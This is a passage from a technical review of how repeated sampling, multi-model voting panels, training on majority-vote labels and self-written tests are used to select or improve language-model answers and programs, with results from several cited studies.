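Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, where the correlations ran from 0.31 to 0.59, than on GPQA, where none exceeded 0.38. This is probably because wrong answers can vary far more among a thousand numbers than among three wrong options. By shuffling the options on GPQA, Ding also found that some of the agreement came from their position rather than their content.

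Numerical estimates make it possible to measure how much of an error repeats from sample to sample. Fermi problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models and divided each error, measured in powers of ten, into three parts:

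error = overall bias of the model + shared error on this question + random error of this sample

Averaging reduces only the random part of a model's error. For the typical model, the error that its samples shared on each question accounted for 91% of the variation in its errors, so averaging 30 samples reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the samples had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

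Letting copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own didn't fix this. After three rounds of such debate, the answers were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared had hardly changed.

### Combining different models

If one model repeats its own mistakes, an alternative is to ask models from different developers. They may make different mistakes, so that their votes are split among several wrong answers but add up on the correct one. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes such a panel with three measured quantities: the average accuracy a of its members, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a model, when wrong, gives the same wrong answer the others tend to give.

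In this model, each problem has its own difficulty, drawn at random, which makes all the panel's members more or less likely to fail together. The probability that all M members agree on the same wrong answer, which Liu calls the shared-error floor, is:

floor = s^M × Π_{j=0..M−1} ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1

The product is the probability that every member is wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all make the same mistake. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of problems. With an error correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12.3%. At that correlation, all four agree on the popular mistake in 0.8% of problems if a wrong model chooses it half the time, and in 8.1% if it does so 90% of the time. No rule based on agreement can detect these cases, because the panel is unanimous.

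Liu tested a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, all from different developers. A more detailed version of the model, which allows for several popular mistakes, predicted the panel's accuracy to within 2.8 points on average across seven benchmarks. Its largest miss was on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53.1% and the panel scored 43.3%. The shared-error floor varied widely:

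| Benchmark | Form of answer | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | Open | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Four options | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | Up to ten options | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The 3.0% on GPQA is small only because the panel rarely agreed. Together, the two figures imply that all four models gave the same answer on about 13% of the questions, and that nearly a quarter of those answers were wrong. Liu found that some of these errors came from a shared convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

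Liu also used the panel to choose among 12 candidate solutions by Qwen3-235B. Each panel member solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the panel's most common answer determined the choice. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, the panel chose a correct candidate 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for ordinary self-consistency and 79.1% for oracle selection. A model scoring its own candidates reached only 62.2%.

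The panel was also compared with four reward models, which are verifiers trained on labeled examples. Some of them, called process reward models, score each step. The panel had the highest accuracy on three of four benchmarks and tied for the highest on the fourth. But its lead over the strongest reward model could be due to chance on MATH-500 (96.6% vs. 95.6%) and GPQA (35.9% vs. 32.3%). The results show that a panel can match good reward models without labels, but they are weaker evidence that it beats the best of them.

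The comparison also favors the panel, because its members solve each problem afresh while a reward model only reads the candidates. Some of the gain may come from adding other strong models. To isolate the effect of variety, Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated samples from one model of equal accuracy. The distinct models did better by 12.5 to 16.7 points, but the comparison covered only 30 problems.

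The panel requires four complete solutions per problem. Liu reduced this number by running two models first and adding the other two only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 solutions per problem.

For code, Liu used hard agreement between programs. The programs passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+ 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs agreed, compared with 52.9% when they disagreed. As a confidence signal, agreement had an AUROC of 0.748, which is well above guessing but far from reliable.

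### Why a varied panel can still fail

Results from other subjects are less favorable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

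The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, so the vote still did nearly ten points better than a model picked at random. It lost to the best model partly because the panel was so uneven, with the weakest member at 57.7%. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength. Voting is more attractive when nobody knows which model is best for the task.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Several of the hardest ones referred to a legal document that the models hadn't received, or to a ruling more recent than their training data. One question contained a contradictory figure. The models also tended to miss correct options such as "both" or "none of the above". An agent with a search tool could fix some of these problems, but asking more models that lack the same information would not fix them.

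Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively knew the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure is weak evidence of what the models knew.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the form of a question strongly affects β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Even oracle selection can't score above 1 − β. For 67 models on 330 MATH-500 problems, β was 5.2%. For 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, it was 7.9%, though that was only five problems. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, β was zero, but it was 12.7% on 79 GPQA questions from which Chen had removed the options, so that the models had to write their own answers.

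Researchers often measure instead how strongly the errors of each pair of models are correlated, but this can't determine either the ceiling or the result of a vote. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Wrong models in pool 1 | Wrong models in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, C | B |
| 4 | B, C | C |
| Right by majority vote | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
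| Right by oracle selection | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In both pools, each model is wrong twice and each pair shares exactly one error, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the vote gets one question right in pool 1 and three in pool 2, while the ceiling is higher in pool 1. To find either figure, someone has to grade the answers to a sample of questions and count how many models get each question wrong.

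Chen's experiments suggest that variety helps mainly when the models are about equally good. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average ten points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and two points below on a mix of easier benchmarks. Among models of similar accuracy, a varied group beat the same number of samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The Fermi experiments had a similar result. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using each one alone, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of only the best model.

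How accurate the models are can matter more than how different they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then both accept the same false claim with probability:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

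Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the effect with classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

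They also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Like the d/2 bound, the method gives only a minimum, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

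Adding more models doesn't remove errors that they share. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models accept or reject facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to misleading questions. Models from different families had an average underlying error correlation of about 0.6, while repeated samples of one model were nearly identical. In a simplified committee whose members all have accuracy p and correlation ρ, the error of a majority vote approaches this limit as the committee grows:

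Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limiting error rate is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single member. If the errors were independent, the limit would be zero.

A majority may also be the wrong threshold. If accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, the committee should require more approvals. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold based on the harm from each kind of mistake reduced the average loss by about 13%, and accounting for shared errors reduced it by about three more points. Both adjustments required labeled examples to estimate how often each model makes each kind of mistake.

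Newer models can agree closely on judgments that people don't share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with one another, but only between 0.524 and 0.597 with the human consensus. Their majority vote scored 0.568 with the consensus, no better than the best single model. Anyone judging the models by their agreement with one another would have overestimated how well they matched the human standard.

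### Training on the vote

A majority vote can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the known answer with the model's own majority answer, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning.

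The model generates 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The model is updated using 32 of these answers, then generates new ones, and the most common of those becomes the new label. It trains on the benchmark's questions but never uses the benchmark's correct answers.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, this raised single-sample accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the five other models in the main experiment gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points there. Some weak models had little to learn from on AIME, and Mistral-Nemo's accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

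The trained model could do better than the original model's majority vote, even though that vote had supplied its first labels. One reason is that the labels can improve during training. In a run on another contest benchmark, both single-sample and majority accuracy kept rising, so later votes produced better labels than earlier ones.

Another reason, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit", is that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose that 10 of 64 answers share the same mistake, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are all different and wrong. The shared mistake wins the vote and becomes the label, so the 10 answers that match it earn a reward they shouldn't, and the 4 correct answers miss one they should get. The 50 scattered errors earn nothing, as they should, so the reward is correct for 50 of the 64 answers, or 78%. If 45 answers share the mistake, 4 are correct,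 and only 15 are scattered errors, the reward is correct for 15 of 64, or 23%.

Even in the favorable case, the only answer that earns a reward is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how repeated training can turn this into a loop. The popular wrong answer earns rewards, so its share of the votes grows and it wins the next vote more easily. The paper proposes using tools to check answers before the vote, adding evidence besides agreement. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority rewards also discard correct minority answers, which are more common on complex problems.

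Wang, Wang and colleagues reduce the damage from unstable votes by updating the model more cautiously when the samples are divided. Their method matched or beat the strongest earlier one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it still treats a wrong answer as a reliable label when a large majority of samples agree on it. They also mention research in which models improved even with spurious rewards, and other researchers' warnings about memorized benchmark questions. Some of the gains from training on votes may therefore have little to do with the quality of the votes.

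Launer and colleagues applied the idea to code, using the same 4-billion-parameter Instruct model as in their voting experiments on LiveCodeBench. In one version, a program earned a reward if its outputs matched those of the program that won the vote. In the other, called pointwise, they took the most common output for each input separately and combined these into a target. This target can be correct on every input even if no single program is. They trained with 32 or 128 programs per problem:

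| Training | Single sample | Majority vote | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| Winning program, 32 samples | 34.4% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Pointwise, 32 samples | 36.6% | 40.5% | 46.6% |
| Winning program, 128 samples | 36.9% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Pointwise, 128 samples | 36.8% | 38.9% | 46.6% |

Training raised single-sample accuracy by up to about six points, but in every version it lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts (best of 64, or pass@64). When Launer and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half, single-sample accuracy rose from 31.6% to as much as 34.5%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the problems used in training.

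They conclude that training mostly gave single attempts some of the benefit that the model could already get from voting. The best single-sample result after training, 36.9%, was still below the 41.2% that the untrained model reached with a vote. Voting added 10.4 points before training, but only 3.6 points for the trained version with the best single-sample score. They found no evidence that the model had improved beyond its original ceiling, whereas the mathematics models of Zuo and colleagues had.

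Their explanation is that the Lucky Hit effect does not hold for code. Because the model's incorrect programs often agreed with one another, many of them earned rewards and training reinforced their errors. One plausible reason is that incorrect programs often fail to handle the same special case and so produce identical outputs, while wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be almost any number.

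The evidence suggests a lower ceiling but is not conclusive. The best-of-64 scores after training have standard errors of about four points, and the declines range from 2.3 to 4.7 points. All four versions declined, but they used the same model and problems, so they are not four independent tests. Liu's results suggest that votes from other models may be a better training signal. When small models trained on solutions that a panel of other models agreed with, they got most of the improvement that training with the correct answers gave them.

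## Choosing a program with tests the agent wrote

Voting compares programs only with one another. A test adds a prediction of the correct output for a particular input. If a model predicts outputs more reliably than it writes programs, its tests can pick out a correct program that would lose a vote. But an agent without a grader has to write these tests itself, so when a program fails one, either the program or the test may be wrong. *ACES* (2026) describes the problem as circular. The agent has neither reliable tests nor reliable programs, and it needs each to judge the other.

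### The table of programs and tests

The agent can run every program on every test and record the results in a table. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, give a small example in which the task is to add two numbers. Programs 1 and 2 are correct and tests 4 and 5 are wrong, but the agent sees only the passes and failures:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
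| Program 1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Program 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The simplest rule, MaxPass, picks the program that passes the most tests. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into a group, then multiplies the number of programs in the group by the number of tests they pass. B4 uses Bayesian statistics to score the same groups:

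| | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs 1 and 2 | 3 each | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² |
| Program 3 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Program 4 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

MaxPass picks program 3, which is wrong, because it passes both wrong tests. CodeT and B4 pick the correct pair.

B4 takes each group in turn and supposes that its programs are the correct ones. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, so this also determines which tests are correct. B4 then scores how well the supposition fits the whole table:

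score = B(n₁ + 1, N₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, N₀ − n₀ + β) × B(n_x + α, N − n_x + 1) × B(n_y + α, M − n_y + 1)

B is the Beta function, which for whole numbers is B(p, q) = (p − 1)!(q − 1)!/(p + q − 1)!. Under the supposition, n_x of the N programs and n_y of the M tests are correct. Running the supposedly wrong programs on the supposedly correct tests gives N₁ results, of which n₁ are passes. Running them on the supposedly wrong tests gives N₀ results, of which n₀ are passes. The settings α and β express prior beliefs. A large α favors large groups, and a large β penalizes a supposition under which wrong programs often pass wrong tests.

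With α = β = 10, the scores for the two leading groups are:

Programs 1 and 2: B(4, 4) × B(4, 11) × B(12, 3) × B(13, 3) = 1.20 × 10⁻¹²

Program 3: B(7, 7) × B(3, 11) × B(11, 4) × B(14, 2) = 1.15 × 10⁻¹³

The first factor decides the choice, since it is about 86 times larger for programs 1 and 2. If programs 1 and 2 are correct, they must have identical results. If only program 3 is correct, two wrong programs produced identical results by coincidence, which is less likely.

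### What each rule assumes

MaxPass works when correct programs pass clearly more tests than wrong ones, even if most of the tests are wrong. Chen, Hong and colleagues based the default values in their simulations on programs and tests that CodeGen, an early code model, wrote for HumanEval. About 20% of the programs and 30% of the tests were correct. A wrong program passed 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones.

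With 30 tests, 9 are then correct and 21 are wrong. A correct program passes 9 tests, while a wrong program passes on average:

0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 21 = 5.7

A correct program therefore leads by 3.3 tests even though most of the tests are wrong. But by the paper's approximation, a given wrong program still has about a 5% chance of passing at least 9 tests. If wrong programs' results are independent, the chance that at least one passes that many is 34% with eight wrong programs and 98% with eighty. Sampling more programs can therefore make MaxPass worse, whereas adding correct tests improves it.

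CodeT copes better with a large number of programs, provided that correct ones are common enough. As the agent samples more programs, each group's share of them stabilizes, so CodeT in effect scores each group by its share times the number of tests it passes. For example, if 20% of the programs are correct and pass 9 tests, they score 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. If another 15% share an error and pass 14 tests, they score 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 and win. As with a large majority vote, sampling more programs then makes the wrong result more certain.

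B4 assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. A wrong test expects one particular wrong output, so a program has to make the same mistake to pass it. In data from five code models on HumanEval, wrong programs usually passed almost none of the wrong tests. They passed anywhere from none to all of the correct tests, depending on the problem.

If programs and tests share a misreading of the task, all three rules can choose a wrong program. In the CodeGen example, if wrong programs passed 30% of the wrong tests instead of 10%, they would pass 9.9 tests on average, more than the correct programs. Or suppose seven of ten programs follow the same misreading and pass eight of ten tests, including three written from that misreading, while the other three programs are correct and pass seven. The misread programs then beat the correct ones by 8 to 7 under MaxPass and 56 to 21 under CodeT,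 and B4 chooses them too. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that similar wrong programs may pass and fail the same tests, which B4's calculation doesn't account for.

Writing the programs and tests separately helps only partly. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a model writes tests for industrial controller programs, then writes the programs without seeing the tests, so it can't fit either one to the other's mistakes. But it writes both from the same description. Suppose a motor should keep running after the operator releases the start button, but the model interprets the description to mean that the motor should stop. It will then write programs that stop the motor and tests that require it to stop, so the tests won't catch the error.

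### Two estimates of one probability

Menet and colleagues treat these selection rules as different ways to estimate the probability that a program is correct according to the model's own understanding of the task. Code-based rules estimate it by how often another sampled program would behave the same way, and test-based rules by how often the program would pass a newly written set of tests for the task.

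| Rule | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agreement, hard or soft | How closely other programs' results match this program's |
| Hard MaxPass | Share of test suites in which the program passes every test |
| Soft MaxPass | Average share of tests passed per suite |
| CodeT, hard or soft | Agreement multiplied by the average share of tests passed |

They call a model code-test calibrated if its programs and tests give the same probability for every program c:

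P(another sampled program behaves exactly like c) = P(c passes every test in a sampled suite)

Suppose 60% of a model's programs mishandle empty lists in the same way and 30% are correct. If the model is calibrated, 60% of its test suites accept the buggy program and 30% accept the correct one. Agreement and MaxPass then both pick the buggy program, so calibration doesn't guarantee a correct choice. If the model instead usually writes the correct expected output for an empty list in its tests, it is no longer calibrated, but MaxPass picks the correct program while agreement still picks the buggy one.

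The two kinds of rule can therefore differ when a model isn't calibrated, and either can be better. Agreement could do better if a model wrote correct programs but poor tests. In the experiments by Menet and colleagues, MaxPass consistently did better than agreement, which suggests that the models' tests contained information about the right answers that a count of similar programs missed.

The difference may also arise because the comparison used only test results, not full outputs. Ten programs that fail every test therefore count as agreeing, even if each produces a different wrong output, and they can win a vote. MaxPass gives them a score of zero. Comparing full outputs would separate many of these programs and might reduce the advantage of test-based rules.

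### Results of the selection experiments

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared the rules on problems for which a model had written both correct and wrong programs. The models wrote up to 100 programs and 100 tests per problem. These are some of the results, in percentages of problems solved, with B4 shown as a range over three settings:

| Model and problems | Random | Largest group | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 |
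|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5 | 44.8 | 28.6 | 51.5 | 56.8–58.0 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 70.6–73.1 |
| Codex, APPS competition | 7.9 | 3.1 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 23.1–25.2 |

CodeGen's tests were so unreliable that MaxPass did worse than a random pick. On the APPS competition problems, the largest group was usually wrong, but the tests still helped. B4 beat CodeT by a relative 6% to 8% on average, and by 10% to 12% on problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct. B4's three settings lie in the range that worked best on these same benchmarks, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

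Codex and CodeGen are now very old models. Menet and colleagues used three newer open-weight models: Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1. The last two reason at length before answering, and Qwen3-235B does not. Each model wrote ten programs and ten test suites per task, and the researchers ran the experiment with five random seeds. The tasks came from BigCodeBenchHard (148 difficult tasks using many software libraries), QiskitHumanEvalSim (143 quantum programming tasks) and LeetCodeDataset (228 programming puzzles).

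With Qwen3 on the quantum tasks, a random pick solved 52.7% and oracle selection 67.8%. The rules came out as follows:

| Rule | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| CodeT | 59.0% | 62.2% |
| MaxPass | 61.4% | 63.2% |

B4 solved 60.6%. The same model's results on all three benchmarks show how much the gain depends on the task:

| | BigCodeBenchHard | QiskitHumanEvalSim | LeetCodeDataset |
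|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 27.4% | 52.7% | 18.6% |
| B4 | 33.2% | 60.6% | 25.2% |
| Soft MaxPass | 35.4% | 63.2% | 25.1% |
| Oracle selection | 46.4% | 67.8% | 28.6% |
| Share recovered by soft MaxPass | 42% | 69% | 65% |

The model had some outside help on LeetCode, because the task descriptions usually include examples with correct outputs, which it could copy into its tests.

GPT-OSS gained even more on the quantum tasks. A random pick solved 42.0%, hard MaxPass 48.5% and soft MaxPass 54.1%. Soft scoring is less noisy, as the signal-to-noise theorem predicts, and it tolerates wrong tests better. Under hard MaxPass, a single wrong test makes a correct program fail the whole suite. If each test in a seven-test suite has a 90% chance of being correct, only 48% of suites contain no wrong test (0.9⁷). Under soft MaxPass, a correct program still gets credit for the tests it passes.

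On BigCodeBenchHard, GPT-OSS gained about one point, from 37.2% to 38.2%, with either soft MaxPass or soft CodeT. Hard MaxPass and hard CodeT both solved 37.3%, barely different from a random pick. The same model and rule can therefore gain twelve points on one set of tasks and one point on another.

MaxPass was much weaker than CodeT and B4 in the earlier experiments, but soft MaxPass matched or beat both in the newer ones. The theory suggests this is because the newer experiments used ten programs instead of 100, so fewer wrong programs could get a high score by luck, and because newer models probably write correct tests more often. An agent that samples hundreds of programs may still do better with CodeT or B4.

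### Whether a more exact calculation helps

As a shortcut, B4 treats programs that pass the same tests as either all correct or all wrong, even though its own statistical model allows for one to be correct and another wrong. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) removes this shortcut and calculates each program's exact probability of being correct by adding up the probabilities of every case in which it is correct.

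The exact calculation can change the choice. Suppose there are four programs and two tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | fail | fail |
| Q | fail | pass |
| R | fail | pass |
| S | pass | pass |

With all of B4's prior settings equal to one, P and S tie for the highest score at 1/6300, and the pair Q and R scores 1/6480. But the pair's score covers only the case in which Q and R are both correct. Either could also be correct when the other is wrong, which adds 1/17280 for each. Including these cases, Q and R each have a 36% probability of being correct, compared with 27% each for P and S.

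The exact calculation almost never changes which program is chosen. Cai applied both versions to 807 tables of program and test results from earlier research, using B4's three standard settings. The two versions made the same choice in all 2,421 comparisons. They also agreed in all 4,035 comparisons on another 1,345 tables from the *CoSPlay* experiments.

This happens because of B4's standard settings, which, taken literally, amount to assuming that about 99.9% of the programs are correct. That assumption is unrealistic, but it makes B4 favor large groups and makes it far more probable that a whole group is correct than that only part of it is.

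Cai also tried 80 combinations of settings, including much weaker prior beliefs. The choice changed in 67 of 64,560 comparisons on the first set of tables and 85 of 107,600 on the second. Of those 85, four increased the chance of picking a program that passed the available hidden tests, five reduced it and 76 made no difference. If B4 picks a wrong program, the cause is nearly always its assumptions or the tests, so more exact arithmetic won't fix it.

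The *CoSPlay* tables also cast doubt on one of B4's assumptions, that all correct programs pass exactly the same tests. In 156 of the 1,345 tables, at least two programs passed the available hidden tests but had different results on the self-written ones. Some of these programs may have been wrong in ways the hidden tests missed, since each table had at most eight of them. In another 774 tables, no program passed the hidden tests, so no selection rule could have succeeded.

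### Which tests separate right from wrong programs

A correct test doesn't help in choosing a program if every program passes it, as with test 3 in the five-test example. Test 1 is the most useful because only the two correct programs pass it. *ACES* therefore gives more weight to tests that distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, and it estimates how well a test does this without knowing which programs are correct. It sets one test aside and ranks the programs by the remaining tests. If the programs that pass the set-aside test tend to rank above those that fail it, as measured by AUROC, that test gets more weight.

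This works only if the other tests rank the programs reasonably well. In the five-test example, weighting the remaining tests equally gives test 1, which is correct, a value of 0.25 and test 5, which is wrong, 0.67. The two wrong tests both favor program 3, so test 5 appears to agree with the rest and test 1 to contradict them. Adding tests can average out scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that many tests share.

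Menet and colleagues examined 261,566 tests that Qwen3 had written. Fewer than 0.1% were trivial checks that always pass. On average, a test rejected 37% of the programs, but for most tests, either most programs passed or most failed. The researchers interpret the tests that most programs passed as basic checks and those that most failed as demanding ones, such as tests of unusual inputs. But most programs would also fail a test with a wrong expected output, so a high failure rate doesn't show that a test is good.

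The tests were least reliable where selection recovered the least. In the first round of a related experiment, 41% of the programs that passed Qwen3's tests on BigCodeBenchHard were correct, compared with 73% on the quantum tasks and 74% on LeetCode. Each BigCodeBenchHard suite had about ten tests, more than on the quantum tasks, so a lack of tests doesn't explain the difference.

Software engineers often judge tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage doesn't measure whether the tests' expected outputs are right. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) analyzed 14,320 sets of results from model-written tests and excluded 28% of them, mostly because the tests didn't compile or run properly. In 623 cases, the test ran but its expected output didn't match what the code did. A coverage tool can still count the lines that ran before such a test failed.

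*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) notes that self-written tests can also favor easy cases or miss unusual ones. It uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate the model's uncertainty about a program rather than to choose a program. An agent could choose a program with CodeT and then withhold it if this uncertainty were high.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write tests that are correct and expose wrong programs. The model reads each candidate program and writes tests aimed at it. The method then pools all the tests and counts how many each candidate passes. During training, the tests are checked against a known correct solution, so the method relies on grading done in advance.

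### Why good programmers can write poor tests

A model's skill at writing programs does not reliably predict the quality of its tests. On LeetCode, a random program was correct 69% of the time for GPT-OSS, 63% for MiniMax-M2.1 and 19% for Qwen3. Yet Menet and colleagues found that GPT-OSS and MiniMax wrote much worse test suites than Qwen3. When GPT-OSS and MiniMax received feedback from their own tests, their programs passed the benchmark's tests far more often than they passed the self-written ones, so many of the self-written tests must have rejected correct programs.

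One likely reason is that a test requires the model to work out an exact answer, while a program leaves this to the computer. Suppose the task is to count the prime numbers below a given limit. A correct program takes a few lines. To write a test with a limit of 10,000, the model has to know that the answer is 1,229 or work it out without running code. It could choose a limit of 10, where the answer is easy to find (4), but many wrong programs would also pass that test.

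## Revising work from the agent's own test results

An agent can also use tests to improve a program, as in self-debugging, rather than to choose among finished programs. If the agent wrote the tests itself, it has to decide after each failure whether the program or the test is wrong.

Menet and colleagues studied a simple version of this loop. In each round, the model writes tests from the task description, then a program that should pass them. A computer runs the tests, and the model uses the results to write a short summary of what went wrong with the program and with the tests. In the next round, the model writes new tests and a new program from the task description and all the earlier summaries. After ten rounds, the agent submits the last program.

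Keeping a separate summary of each round worked better than keeping one running list of lessons. The agent solved 72.1% of LeetCode tasks with separate summaries and 60.6% with the running list. But separate summaries make the instructions longer each round. In the experiments with it, Qwen3-235B processed 119 million tokens, of which only 17 million were new text.

A wrong test can make the agent break a correct program. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) describes a HumanEval problem that GPT-4o solved at the first attempt. One of the tests GPT-4o had written expected the answer 1 where the task required 4, and when GPT-4o was told that the program had failed this test, it changed the program and got it wrong. When it instead traced the code step by step on the test's input, it kept the correct program. The older models in the paper consistently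 did better with this second method on self-contained problems.

### The loss that feedback cannot remove

Menet and colleagues analyze the loop as a form of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown rewards. It picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far, so its choices vary at first and then concentrate on what has worked. The researchers argue that language models learn to do something similar because their training data includes code histories in which failed attempts come before a working fix.

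Here an option x is a program together with a set of tests. Its reward r(x) is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't, and it has two parts:

r(x) = r_obs(x) + r_hid(x)

The observable part, r_obs, is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The hidden part, r_hid, is the true reward minus that share. A wrong program that passes all its tests has an observable part of 1 and a hidden part of −1.

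If x* is the best option and x_n is the agent's choice in round n, the expected loss over T rounds is at most:

E[Σ_{n=1..T} (r(x*) − r(x_n))] ≤ β√(T × Γ_T) + T × Δ

Γ_T is the agent's uncertainty about the test results, added up over the rounds. β is a factor that grows very slowly with the number of possible programs and tests. Δ is the loss per round that would remain even if the agent knew how every program would do on every test. Dividing by T gives the average loss per round:

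average loss ≤ β√(Γ_T / T) + Δ

By running code, the agent learns how a library behaves or which syntax is valid. Once it has little left to learn, Γ_T stops growing, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term. The second term doesn't change with more rounds, because it comes from what the task description leaves unspecified.

Suppose a description doesn't specify what a function should do with an empty list. Of the people who might write this description, 70% want the function to return 0 and 30% want an error. By running code, the agent can learn how to implement either behavior, but not which one this user wants. Thompson sampling returns 0 in 70% of cases and an error in 30%, so it is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and Δ is 0.42. An agent that always returned 0 would be right 70% of the time, so Δ is the limit for Thompson sampling but not for every way of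 choosing.

Menet and colleagues call the result a stylized description of how models behave, not a guarantee, because models only approximate Thompson sampling. The proof also assumes that the observable and hidden parts of the reward are independent, which is doubtful because the hidden part is the true reward minus the observable part.

### Feedback from true tests and from self-written tests

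To measure Δ, Menet and colleagues ran the loop with Qwen3-235B twice, once with self-written tests and once with the benchmark's true tests. The difference between the two final scores is their estimate of the loss:

| | BigCodeBenchHard | QiskitHumanEvalSim | LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written tests, first round | 33.4% | 53.0% | 24.7% |
| Self-written tests, tenth round | 33.1% | 56.2% | 72.1% |
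| True tests, tenth round | 63.8% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Estimated loss, in points | 30.7 | 16.1 | about 0 |

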